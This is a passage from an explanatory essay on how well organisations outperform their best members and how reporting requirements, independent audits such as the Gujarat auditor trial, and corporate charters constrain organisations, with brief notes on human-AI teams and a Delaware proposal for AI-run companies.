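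Internal prediction markets also pool employees' forecasts into a single forecast, the market price. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied such markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015). At all three, the markets were more accurate than company experts, with a mean squared error up to 25% lower. Because that measure squares each error, the typical error was at most about 13% lower.

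This is good evidence that a company can know more than the experts it relies on, but weaker evidence that it can outdo its best forecaster, who may not be one of those experts. Google's market was also too optimistic, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that the more experienced and successful traders bet against such errors. Some employees' forecasts therefore seem to have been more accurate than the market price.

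### Parallel work and reaction time

Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to deal with one item. In his example of sending a large file, a disk in the post can carry a huge amount of data but takes days to arrive, while an old dial-up connection starts delivering immediately but carries very little.

A large organisation can get through far more work than one person, but it doesn't necessarily finish each task faster. Suppose a tax office has a million returns to check and each takes half an hour. One clerk would need 250 years, while 5,000 clerks could finish in two and a half working weeks. Each return would still take half an hour to check, and most people would wait much longer for their turn.

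Extra staff help less when some steps depend on earlier ones. If a tenth of a job must be done in sequence, no number of people can finish it more than ten times as fast as one person, a limit that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Even an employee who can act without approval, like the one in the Target shop, can react only at human speed. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why corporations can be controlled, because even governments can sometimes move quickly enough to deal with them.

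### Experiments with puzzles

Psychologists usually compare a group with the same number of people working separately. A group may beat the average person only because it has one good member, so the harder test is whether it beats the best of those working alone.

In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006) asked people to crack a code in which ten letters stood for ten numbers. On each turn, an individual or group proposed an equation in letters, learned the answer in letters, then made a guess about the code and learned whether it was right. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns than the best of an equal number of people working alone. In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, Wiley and Jensen (2006) also found that groups of three beat the best individuals at working out which digits the letters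 in a sum stand for.

In the code experiment, pairs did worse than larger groups, but groups of five did no better than groups of three. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the researchers thought it more efficient to use three people when larger groups would do no better. The results are therefore a poor basis for predicting what a company of a thousand people could do.

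These puzzles suit groups because members can check one another's reasoning and the experimenter tells them whether a guess is right. Groups did less well in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, where people had to infer a hidden rule. Groups of four were as good as the best of four individuals at rejecting implausible rules, but only as good as the second-best at finding the correct one.

The way a group makes decisions can improve its performance. In *When none of us perform better than all of us together* (Meslec, 2014), 333 students ranked 15 items by their importance for survival, first alone and then in groups of about four. Some groups were taught, through an analogy, to look for their best member's answer. Relative to that member, they did better than groups that chose their own way of deciding. A company might get more from its best people by changing how its meetings work,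 although its employees, unlike the students, may have careers and budgets to protect.

### Whether harder tasks favour groups

Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, made one task harder in measured steps. Participants assigned students to rooms, trying to satisfy the students' preferences while obeying rules about who could live near whom. An easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers first measured the ability of 1,200 people working alone. Then 196 groups of three, communicating by text chat, and 234 individuals each completed five more tasks.

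The researchers compared each group with three similar people who had worked alone. They picked the best of the three by their performance in the first phase, much as a manager might choose someone on their record.

| Measure | Group compared with the best individual on that measure |
|---|---|
| Quality of the solution | Slightly worse overall |
| Speed | As fast on the hardest task |
| Efficiency (quality divided by time taken) | Worse on simple tasks, better on the hardest |

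The groups tried more solutions, and a wider variety of them, but did not find better answers than the highest scorers. Their advantage was finding a good answer quickly. Efficiency here is measured in elapsed time rather than hours of labour, so a manager who gave the job to one person would have two others free for other work.

Timestamps show that on the hardest task the groups reached their best solution sooner, perhaps because they divided the work. At every level of difficulty, after finding their best solution, they spent extra time searching further and then agreeing to submit. They failed to submit their best solution 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the highest scorers. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest letting one member decide when to stop, and saving the best solution so that the group can return to it.

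*Better together* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern with the same kind of task. Participants worked alone or in groups of three on video calls. On easy tasks, groups averaged 100% of the maximum score and individuals 94%. On harder tasks, groups averaged 90% and individuals 94%, a difference that just missed statistical significance. But the study had only 85 of the 152 participants planned, and its harder tasks were much easier than the hardest ones in the 2021 experiment. The analysis also treated the 21 people in each group condition as separate results, although they made up only seven groups, which makes the findings look more certain than they are.

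Greater difficulty doesn't favour groups on every kind of task. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020) reports that when pairs classified wildlife photographs, the drawbacks of having to agree on an answer could outweigh the benefits.

*The Task Space*, a study in *Management Science*, gives the broadest comparison. It covers 20 tasks at three levels of difficulty, with 1,231 people working alone or in groups of three or six. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual on 19 of the 20 tasks but beat the best individual on only five. Depending on the task and conditions, they performed from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better.

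Groups had a clear advantage over the best individual at making words from a set of letters, but not at writing advertisements, although psychologists usually class both as tasks of generating ideas. They beat the average person at assigning rooms, but not the best one. They had no advantage at Whac-a-Mole, a game of hitting targets as they pop up, and did worse as it got harder. Their advantage on creative tasks depended on whether people could check the answers objectively. This fits Miles's argument that a group can use only the good ideas it recognises.

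### Whether groups have a general intelligence

A person who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, and psychologists call the ability behind this pattern general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for something similar in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. The second study used 152 groups of two to five people. The two studies had 699 participants in total.

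Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in the first study and 44% in the second, about as much as general intelligence does in individuals. In the first study, a group's score on this factor also predicted how well it played draughts against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52.

Across both studies, a group's score on this factor correlated only weakly with its members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of its most intelligent member (0.19). Groups scored higher when their members did better on a test of reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and lower when a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the eyes test.

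These results suggest that a company can't make a good team just by hiring the cleverest people. But the collective intelligence factor compares groups only with other groups, so the results don't show that a team outperforms its cleverest member. Every group in the study could have a collective intelligence score and still do worse than its best member on every task.

Later researchers have disagreed about how useful the collective intelligence factor is. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of only 0.26 between the factor and performance on other tasks, which means the factor explained about 7% of the differences in groups' performance on those tasks. Most of the studies did not account for members' own intelligence. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, analysed 22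 studies covering 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. The way members worked together predicted this factor best, followed by their individual skill.

Two of the five researchers on that analysis, Anita Woolley and Thomas Malone, had also worked on the original study, and *High-performing teams* notes a general lack of independent research. It also cites a review which found that a single factor fits performance on well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, but not on tasks that involve planning, conflict or creativity. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) has since reanalysed the 22 studies and divided the ability into collective memory, attention and reasoning. Most of a company's important decisions involve planning and conflict, and the evidence for one general ability is weakest for such tasks.

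### Teams that include AI

When a group includes AI, its best member may be the AI. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Combinations tended to do worse when the task was to make a decision and better when it was to create something. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person usually made the result worse, presumably because people overruled good advice or accepted bad advice.

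In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble working on product development. People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of two-person teams without it. A company may therefore get some of the benefits of a team from one employee using AI.

Both findings come from older AI systems, and the effects may be larger or smaller with more capable ones. The experiments in the 2024 review all appeared before mid-2023. The review's result for strong AI suggests that a company using a system better than its managers would gain most by having the managers intervene less.

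### The answer for each kind of task

The evidence supports different answers for different tasks.

| Task | Does a group beat its best member? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Large jobs that people can divide, such as a census | Yes, by a huge margin in volume and breadth | The skill of the person doing each part |
| Logic puzzles with answers people can check | Often, with three or more people | Little or no gain from adding more people |
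| Forecasts | It can beat appointed experts; the best forecaster may still do better | Errors that members share |
| Complex planning with many constraints | Sometimes in efficiency, but not in the quality of the plan | Time spent agreeing, and good solutions left unused |
| Strategy and original ideas | Only if people recognise the best idea | The judgement of whoever chooses |
| Quick reactions | No | The speed of the person who reacts |

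Apart from the prediction markets, nearly all of this evidence comes from small groups, most of them strangers, who worked together for a few hours at most. Real organisations have the advantage that they can choose their members, keep records for decades and learn from repeated mistakes. They also have rivalries and chains of command that laboratory groups lack, so the results could understate or overstate how well organisations perform. Nobody has given a large sample of whole companies or ministries the kind of varied test that Woolley and colleagues gave to small groups.

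For many tasks, an organisation cannot be compared with its best member, since no aircraft maker can ask its best engineer to build an airliner alone. Decisions are easier to test. Before every major decision, a company could ask each of its executives to record privately what they would do, and later compare their choices with what the company did. It would have to identify the best executive from one set of decisions and then test that person on another. Otherwise the top score might partly reflect luck, which would make the company look worse than it is. If 20 executives tossed coins to make ten yes-or-no decisions, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one of them got eight or more right.

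## How reporting requirements work

Reporting requirements reduce the principal-agent problem by making agents disclose some of what they know and their principals don't. A shareholder who could never run an airline can still see from its accounts that it is running out of cash. Some treaties require states to report to one another, and some laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents. But most of the evidence on whether reporting works comes from companies, charities and local governments.

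The designers of a reporting requirement must decide what the organisation reports, who measures it, who verifies the measurement, who reads the result and who can act on it. A weakness in any one of these can make the whole requirement ineffective. Suppose it would cost a factory £100,000 to stop polluting a river, the fine for polluting is £500,000, and the regulator acts on half of the violations it learns about. If one violation in five appears in a report, the expected fine is 0.2 × 0.5 × £500,000 = £50,000, so polluting is cheaper than stopping. If four in five appear, and the fine and the regulator's rate of enforcement stay the same, the expected fine is £200,000 and stopping is cheaper.

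### Three kinds of report

| | US listed company's annual accounts | US charity's Form 990 | British government department's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reports | Income, assets, debts and main risks | Income, spending by purpose and leaders' pay | Spending against what Parliament authorised |
| Who measures | The company's staff | The charity's staff | The department's staff |
| Who verifies | An audit firm that the company pays | Often nobody, unless a state or a funder requires an audit | The National Audit Office |
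| Who reads | Investors, lenders and analysts | Donors, journalists and charity-rating websites | Parliament's Public Accounts Committee |
| Who can act | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), shareholders and courts | The Internal Revenue Service and state attorneys general | Parliament and ministers |

Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have a strong reason to look for false figures in a listed company's accounts. The weak point is the auditor, because its client is the company it audits. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put auditors under an oversight board that can inspect and fine them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, note that three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

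Most larger American charities must file Form 990 every year and let the public see it. On the form, they report how much they spend on programmes, management and fundraising, and what they pay their directors and senior staff. A charity's officer signs the form under penalty of perjury, but federal tax law does not require an auditor to check the figures first.

A British government department can't choose its auditor. The head of the National Audit Office is an officer of the House of Commons whom ministers cannot dismiss, and the Public Accounts Committee can question the department's most senior official about the findings. But the auditor can't make the department change, even when its reports are accurate and public. Every year since the late 1980s, under many governments, auditors have formally objected to the accounts of Britain's main welfare department because it loses so much money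 to fraud and error in benefits.

### Evidence from shares and mines

Before 1964, federal disclosure rules applied to American companies listed on an exchange but not to those whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers. Amendments passed that year extended the rules to the larger over-the-counter companies. According to Greenstone and colleagues, these companies had to give shareholders audited financial information, details of matters coming up at shareholder meetings, and a record of insiders' holdings and trades. The amendments changed nothing for companies already on the New York Stock Exchange, so researchers could use those as a comparison.

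*Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) found that shares in the most affected companies rose about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply. It estimated an extra return of between 11.5% and 22.1% from when the law was first proposed to when it took effect, and concluded that the benefits to shareholders were much larger than the cost of complying.

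Share prices are only indirect evidence of conduct. The researchers think that disclosure made managers focus more on shareholder value, but they could not tell how much of the shareholders' gain came at the expense of insiders. If they are right, the rules made these companies serve their shareholders better, which may not help people who live near a company's factory. Disclosure tends to favour people who read a company's reports and can punish it for their contents.

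The Dodd-Frank Act, an American financial law of 2010, requires mine owners registered with the SEC to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public, so the law mostly changed where they appeared and who was likely to notice them. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners were not registered. After the change, the registered owners' mines had fewer injuries and fewer citations from inspectors for safety violations.

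In an earlier version of the study, Christensen and colleagues put both reductions at about 11%. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* summarises a version covering 151 mine owners, in which injuries fell by 13%. Mines report their own injuries and might have hidden some, but citations, which government inspectors issue, fell by a similar amount. Labour productivity also fell, which suggests that the companies spent time on safety that would otherwise have gone into production.

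Investors seem to have supplied the pressure. According to *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, another early version, a company lost an average of 0.39% of its value when it disclosed an "imminent danger" order, which inspectors issue when miners could soon be killed or badly hurt. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $3.9 million. But the study was not a randomised experiment, and large listed owners might have become more careful anyway, because an explosion at a listed company's mine in West Virginia had killed 29 people a few months before the law passed.

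### Audits of local governments

Brazil and Indonesia provide stronger evidence because audits there were assigned at random. From 2003, Brazil's federal audit office chose municipalities by lottery and sent auditors to examine how they had spent federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. The study's data covered 1,949 municipalities, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs and promotes randomised trials (*The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*).

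Voters were one audience for these reports. They can respond only to findings they have seen, so Ferraz and Finan (2005), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, used the lottery to compare places audited before an election with places audited afterwards. But Avis and colleagues modelled mayors' decisions and attributed most of the fall in corruption to fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as legal penalties.

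A later study of the same programme, Ferrali and Kim's *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, is less encouraging. It accepts that the audits removed corrupt politicians from office. But the only short-run improvement it found among bureaucrats was better management practices, which lasted four years and appeared only in highly corrupt municipalities. The mayor may be the easiest part of a local government to replace, and an audit that leads to a new mayor can leave much of the staff and many of the procedures unchanged.

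*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with money from a national programme. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than the village government's usual annual budget. Villages ordinarily had a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages, before they began to build, that they were certain to be audited.

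Olken then had to estimate how much money had disappeared. After the villagers finished each road, engineers dug ten holes in it to measure the sand, rock and gravel, while surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some sand blows off lorries even when everyone is honest, so he also built four short test roads to find out how much material normally goes missing.

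The certainty of an audit cut missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%, or roughly $750 on an average project, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. People often considered the auditors' agency corrupt, and most of what the auditors found was faulty paperwork rather than proof of theft. But they read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, where officials had to face their neighbours. Audits also led project officials to give more of the jobs to their own relatives. Olken, who ran the study, takes this as a sign that people partly replaced one form of corruption with another.

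He also tried having villagers monitor the spending. Between 30 and 50 people, mostly from the local elite, usually attended the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Sending out hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and some villages also received anonymous comment forms. On average, neither measure reduced missing spending by a statistically significant amount. The invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because workers wanted their own pay, but they had no effect on missing materials, which no particular villager had a reason to count. The comment forms helped only when schools, rather than the village government, handed them out.

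Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that the invitations and forms had a large effect in villages without an audit, but none in villages that expected one. They attribute this to people putting less effort into watching officials when they think a credible auditor will do it. If so, two monitoring schemes together can achieve less than the sum of their separate effects.

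### False figures

When nobody checks an organisation's reports on its own conduct, the reports may show improvements that did not happen. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. The agency publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. Factories are allowed to estimate their releases instead of measuring them. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared the reported figures with readings from EPA air monitors and found that the readings did not always show the large reductions that factories had reported.

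They also used a statistical test for invented numbers. Many naturally varied sets of figures follow Benford's law, under which the first digit is *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% of the figures begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. People who make up numbers tend to spread the digits too evenly. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not fit the pattern. This is a reason to inspect the factories, but it doesn't prove fraud, since rounding can also distort the digits, and an air monitor picks up pollution from many sources.

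Donors and rating websites often favor charities that spend little on fundraising, so a charity that reports its fundraising costs honestly can look worse than one that hides them. Researchers at the Urban Institute and Indiana University examined Form 990s for 2000 and found that 37% of charities that had received at least $50,000 in private donations reported spending nothing on fundraising.

Some of these reports may have been true, because volunteers can run an appeal and a separate foundation can raise money on a charity's behalf. But it is hard to believe that more than a third of such charities raised money for free. Charities can also use some judgement in how they categorise spending. If a letter asks for a donation and explains how to spot the signs of a stroke, the charity may be able to count part of the postage as health education, which can improve its reported figure without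 any change in what it does.

### Good behaviour on test days

An accurate measurement can mislead if the organisation being measured knows when it will happen. For much of the period since the Clean Air Act of 1970, many American air monitors have taken particle readings only once every six days, on dates that the EPA publishes in advance. Using satellite data, the economist Eric Zou (2021) found that the air was dirtier on the other five days, though by less than 2% on average. The gap was larger when a city was at greater risk of breaking the federal standard.

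Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. Zou found that cities issued more public warnings about air quality on monitored days. These warnings encourage people to drive less and companies to cut emissions. A city that fails the standard faces costly restrictions on new industry, so its officials have a reason to care more about the readings than about the air. The gap could have arisen without falsified data or faulty monitors.

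Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. Regulators ran these tests in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a standard pattern of speeds. The company's software recognised the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen eventually admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

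Outsiders discovered this by changing the test conditions. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable equipment in the boots of diesel cars, measured the exhaust on the road, and published their results in 2014. Two Volkswagens polluted far more than they had in the laboratory, but the researchers did not know why, and for more than a year the company told regulators that technical problems were to blame. More frequent laboratory tests would not have helped, because the cars would have passed every time.

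### Reports that nobody uses

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think that much mandatory disclosure fails because the people it is meant for never read it. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they criticise laws that require somebody to give ordinary people information to help them with unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a mortgage or agreeing to surgery. A single document is often too long and too difficult, and people receive so many that even a short one may go unread. Lawmakers keep passing disclosure rules because the rules look helpful, cost the government little and offend few people.

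There is good evidence that people ignore such documents. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to software companies' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Most of those shoppers closed it too soon to have read much of it.

The criticism is weaker for reports with professional readers. Fund managers read mining companies' annual reports, even though few miners' families do, and the mine-safety results suggest that their attention was enough to change what the companies did. A short seller or a tax inspector can act on a document that almost no one else could understand. But even professionals can receive too much information. General Motors sent its regulator death and injury claims, for example, and these did not lead to a prompt recall.

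### The Gujarat auditor trial

A regulator that relies on auditors to check companies has to trust the auditors. The best evidence on how to deal with this problem comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times and measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. The court added safeguards. For example, an audit firm could serve a plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

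In practice the audits were almost worthless. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but measuring properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator didn't trust the reports and barely looked at them. Companies went to court to have the requirement abolished, arguing that the regulator was not following up on the audits.

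The experiment included all 473 plants that were eligible in the regions around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half under new rules from 2009 and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
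- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise checks at plants under the old rules, so the researchers could see how honest the ordinary audits were. The results were especially clear for airborne particles. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

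| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings | 19% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, the audits showed almost 85% of readings at plants under the old rules to be within the limits, but the engineers found that 56% were. About 29 in every 100 readings were therefore falsely reported as compliant. The new rules reduced that by roughly 80%, to about five in every 100.

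Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant was within the limit when it audited a plant under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from changing whom the auditor had to please, rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This is encouraging for anyone trying to manage a large organisation, because a regulator can change a payment system more easily than people's characters.

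The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it could not show how much each contributed. They probably depend on one another. A generous fee without checks would let auditors take the extra money without auditing more accurately, and checks alone would still leave them competing for clients by being lenient. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but something else could have changed at the same time.

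About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules had pollution readings 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimated reduction in air pollution was small and could easily have been due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest, and many of them probably remained over the limit.

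The regulator's enforcement practices explain this pattern. It closed plants, cut off their electricity or threatened closure in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where a reading was over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore risked little by reporting honestly. Better information made the existing penalties work but achieved very little where penalties were weak.

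The average also depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated effect fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the high readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of breaking the rules. About 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the new rules did not make plants more likely to submit one. The researchers tentatively estimated that the changes cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they warned that the engineers might begin to collude with auditors if the scheme ran longer.

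Gujarat's regulator approved changes based on the trial in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that assigns auditors automatically, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits whom. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* notes that the state adopted only some of the changes tested in the trial. The state kept random assignment, repeat checks and the fixed fee, but neither J-PAL account mentions the accuracy bonus.

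India's national government has now adopted part of the idea. Its Environment Audit Rules, issued on 29 August 2025, include random assignment of auditors, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. The rules also bar auditors from projects in which they have a financial or family interest. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs a central fund to pay auditors, so that the organisations they audit do not pay them directly. The trial always combined random assignment with central payment, so it provides no direct evidence that random assignment would work without central payment.

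### European and American rules since 2025

Europe and the United States have been reducing what companies must report. The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 would eventually have covered about 50,000 companies. It required companies to report how environmental and social problems affect their business and how their business affects people and the environment. The first large companies published these reports in 2025.

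In April 2025 the EU postponed the start by two years for most of the others. In December it agreed to exempt most of them permanently, and it gave final approval in February 2026. The directive now covers only companies with more than 1,000 employees and annual sales above €450 million, which excludes well over four-fifths of the companies it originally covered. The EU also dropped a plan to make the outside checks stricter, so auditors of a sustainability report still have to state only that they found nothing to suggest it was wrong, a lower standard than the one for financial accounts.

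In the United States, the SEC adopted a rule in 2024 that would have required listed companies to disclose climate risks and some of them to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. Companies and states challenged the rule in court, and the SEC suspended it. In March 2025, under a new administration, the SEC stopped defending the rule. To expose shell companies, Congress had also required companies to tell the government who ultimately owns them, but the Treasury exempted American companies from this new requirement the same month. In September the EPA proposed to stop collecting greenhouse gas reports from most large emitters, and SEC chairman Paul Atkins said his agency would propose letting listed companies report every six months instead of every quarter.

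Some US states have added their own reporting requirements. A 2023 California law requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to report their emissions, and the state's regulator set August 2026 as the first deadline. Listed companies in the United States and Europe must still produce audited annual accounts.

Supporters of the cuts say the reports cost a lot and few people read them, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider's work gives that argument some support. It is a better reason to drop long narrative sections than to drop basic measurements, because a regulator can't go back and measure a factory's emissions for a year in which nobody recorded them. The complaint that few people read the reports is even weaker against the ownership rule, whose intended readers were police and tax investigators.

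### When to trust a report

A report deserves more trust when someone can check it against evidence the organisation doesn't control. Olken used samples dug from the road, Zou used satellite data, and the West Virginia researchers measured exhaust emissions directly. Regulators don't need to repeat every measurement. In Gujarat, engineers rechecked only a fifth of the readings and still changed what auditors reported. The checker's income also shouldn't depend on pleasing the organisation.

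The organisation must be unable to tell when someone is checking. Suppose a plant breaks its limit on one day in ten. If it can't predict the visits, six random inspections have a 47% chance of finding at least one violation, and 22 have a 90% chance. If the manager knows the dates, any number of visits may find nothing. Even in Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance and only the engineers came unannounced. Continuous monitoring avoids this problem as long as nobody can tamper with the instruments, but the readings still need a price or a penalty attached to them. J-PAL reports that in Surat, plants with continuous monitors that also joined a market in pollution permits emitted 20 to 30% less than plants that had the monitors but stayed under the ordinary rules.

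A report has to measure something close to the harm people care about, and something the organisation can't easily replace with a different harm. When Indonesian officials could no longer steal as much gravel, they found jobs for their relatives instead. A regulator can look for such substitution by occasionally measuring something that is not in the report and that the organisation has no reason to expect.

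Finally, someone has to want accurate reports and be able to act on them. Gujarat's regulator asked for help with its audits, but a regulator that preferred not to know could have kept the old system indefinitely. Volkswagen confessed only when American regulators threatened to withhold approval for the next year's diesel cars. They could do so because the company had no power to overrule them.

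## How specified mandates work

A report is easier to judge when somebody has written down what the organisation is supposed to do. Such a specified mandate can limit an organisation's powers, as when a charity's governing document allows it only to run lifeboats. It can also set a target, as when a minister tells hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours. An organisation can obey a limit by doing nothing, but a target gives it a reason to sacrifice other things to meet it.

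### Single-purpose charters

Monarchs, and later the American states, chartered early business corporations for a particular purpose and a fixed period, as Rostcheck describes. A company formed to build a bridge could not enter another business, and it dissolved when it finished the bridge or its charter expired. Rostcheck regards the charter as a way of containing a powerful agent.

Courts enforced these limits through the doctrine of ultra vires (Latin for "beyond the powers"), under which an act outside a company's stated powers was void. The leading British case is *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v Riche* (1875). The company's founding document allowed it to make and sell railway carriages and to work as mechanical engineers and general contractors. Its directors agreed to finance a railway in Belgium, then backed out, and the builder, Riche, sued. The House of Lords ruled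 that the contract was void because it fell outside the company's purposes, and that even the consent of every shareholder could not have made it valid.

The doctrine needed no inspector, because anyone who dealt with a company outside its purposes risked holding a worthless contract. Banks and suppliers therefore had a reason to read the company's founding document first. But the doctrine penalized the wrong party. When Ashbury's directors exceeded their powers, the company used that fact to escape a contract it no longer wanted.

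### From one purpose to any lawful purpose

Legislatures originally passed a separate act for each company, which was slow and invited bribery. General incorporation laws let anyone who met standard conditions form a company by registering it. New York passed one for manufacturers in 1811, though it capped each company's capital at $100,000 and its life at 20 years. Britain introduced registration for most kinds of business in 1844. Founders could largely write their company's purpose themselves, because a registrar didn't bargain over it as a legislature could.

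Companies wrote very broad lists of purposes. In *Cotman v Brougham* (1918), the House of Lords considered whether a rubber company could underwrite shares in an oil company. The rubber company's list covered almost every kind of business. The judges disliked the drafting but upheld the transaction.

American companies also used trusts to get around the limits in their charters, as Rostcheck points out. In 1882 the shareholders of the various Standard Oil companies handed their shares to a single group of trustees, who could then run the companies as one even though no charter allowed it. Ohio's Supreme Court ruled in 1892 that the Ohio company had exceeded its powers by joining the trust. The court refused the attorney general's request to dissolve the company and only ordered it to leave. By then New Jersey was letting companies own shares in one another, and in 1899 Standard Oil reorganised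 under a New Jersey holding company.

States earned fees from the companies that registered with them, so each had a reason to offer looser terms than its neighbours. Delaware copied New Jersey's approach in 1899, and since 1967 it has let founders state a company's purpose as any lawful activity. A British company's purposes are now unlimited unless its constitution restricts them. Charters stopped limiting what companies could do partly because businesses wanted flexibility for good reasons, and partly because a company could choose which state chartered it.

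Public bodies can't do that, and ultra vires still applies to them because their powers come from statutes and constitutions. In 1991 the House of Lords held that English councils had no power to trade interest-rate swaps, contracts that exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones. Banks could no longer enforce their swaps with dozens of councils, so outsiders again bore much of the loss.

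Delaware is considering a partial return to the old kind of charter, for companies run by AI systems. According to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), such a company could have any lawful purpose except financial services, but the state would have to approve each participant, and the experiment would last only thirty months. The draft also shields the owners from some liability. In October 2026 the chair of a congressional committee wrote to Delaware's governor that the plan could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts.

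### What directors owe shareholders

Even if a company may do anything lawful, its directors have duties, and people often say these include a duty to maximise profit. They usually cite *Dodge v Ford*, a 1919 decision in which the Michigan Supreme Court said a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders".

Henry Ford controlled the Ford Motor Company, which had stopped paying special dividends despite a huge surplus. He wanted to cut car prices and build an enormous new plant, and he said he hoped to spread the benefits of industry to as many people as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares and ran a rival car maker, sued. The court ordered the company to pay about $19 million in dividends but refused to stop the new plant, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

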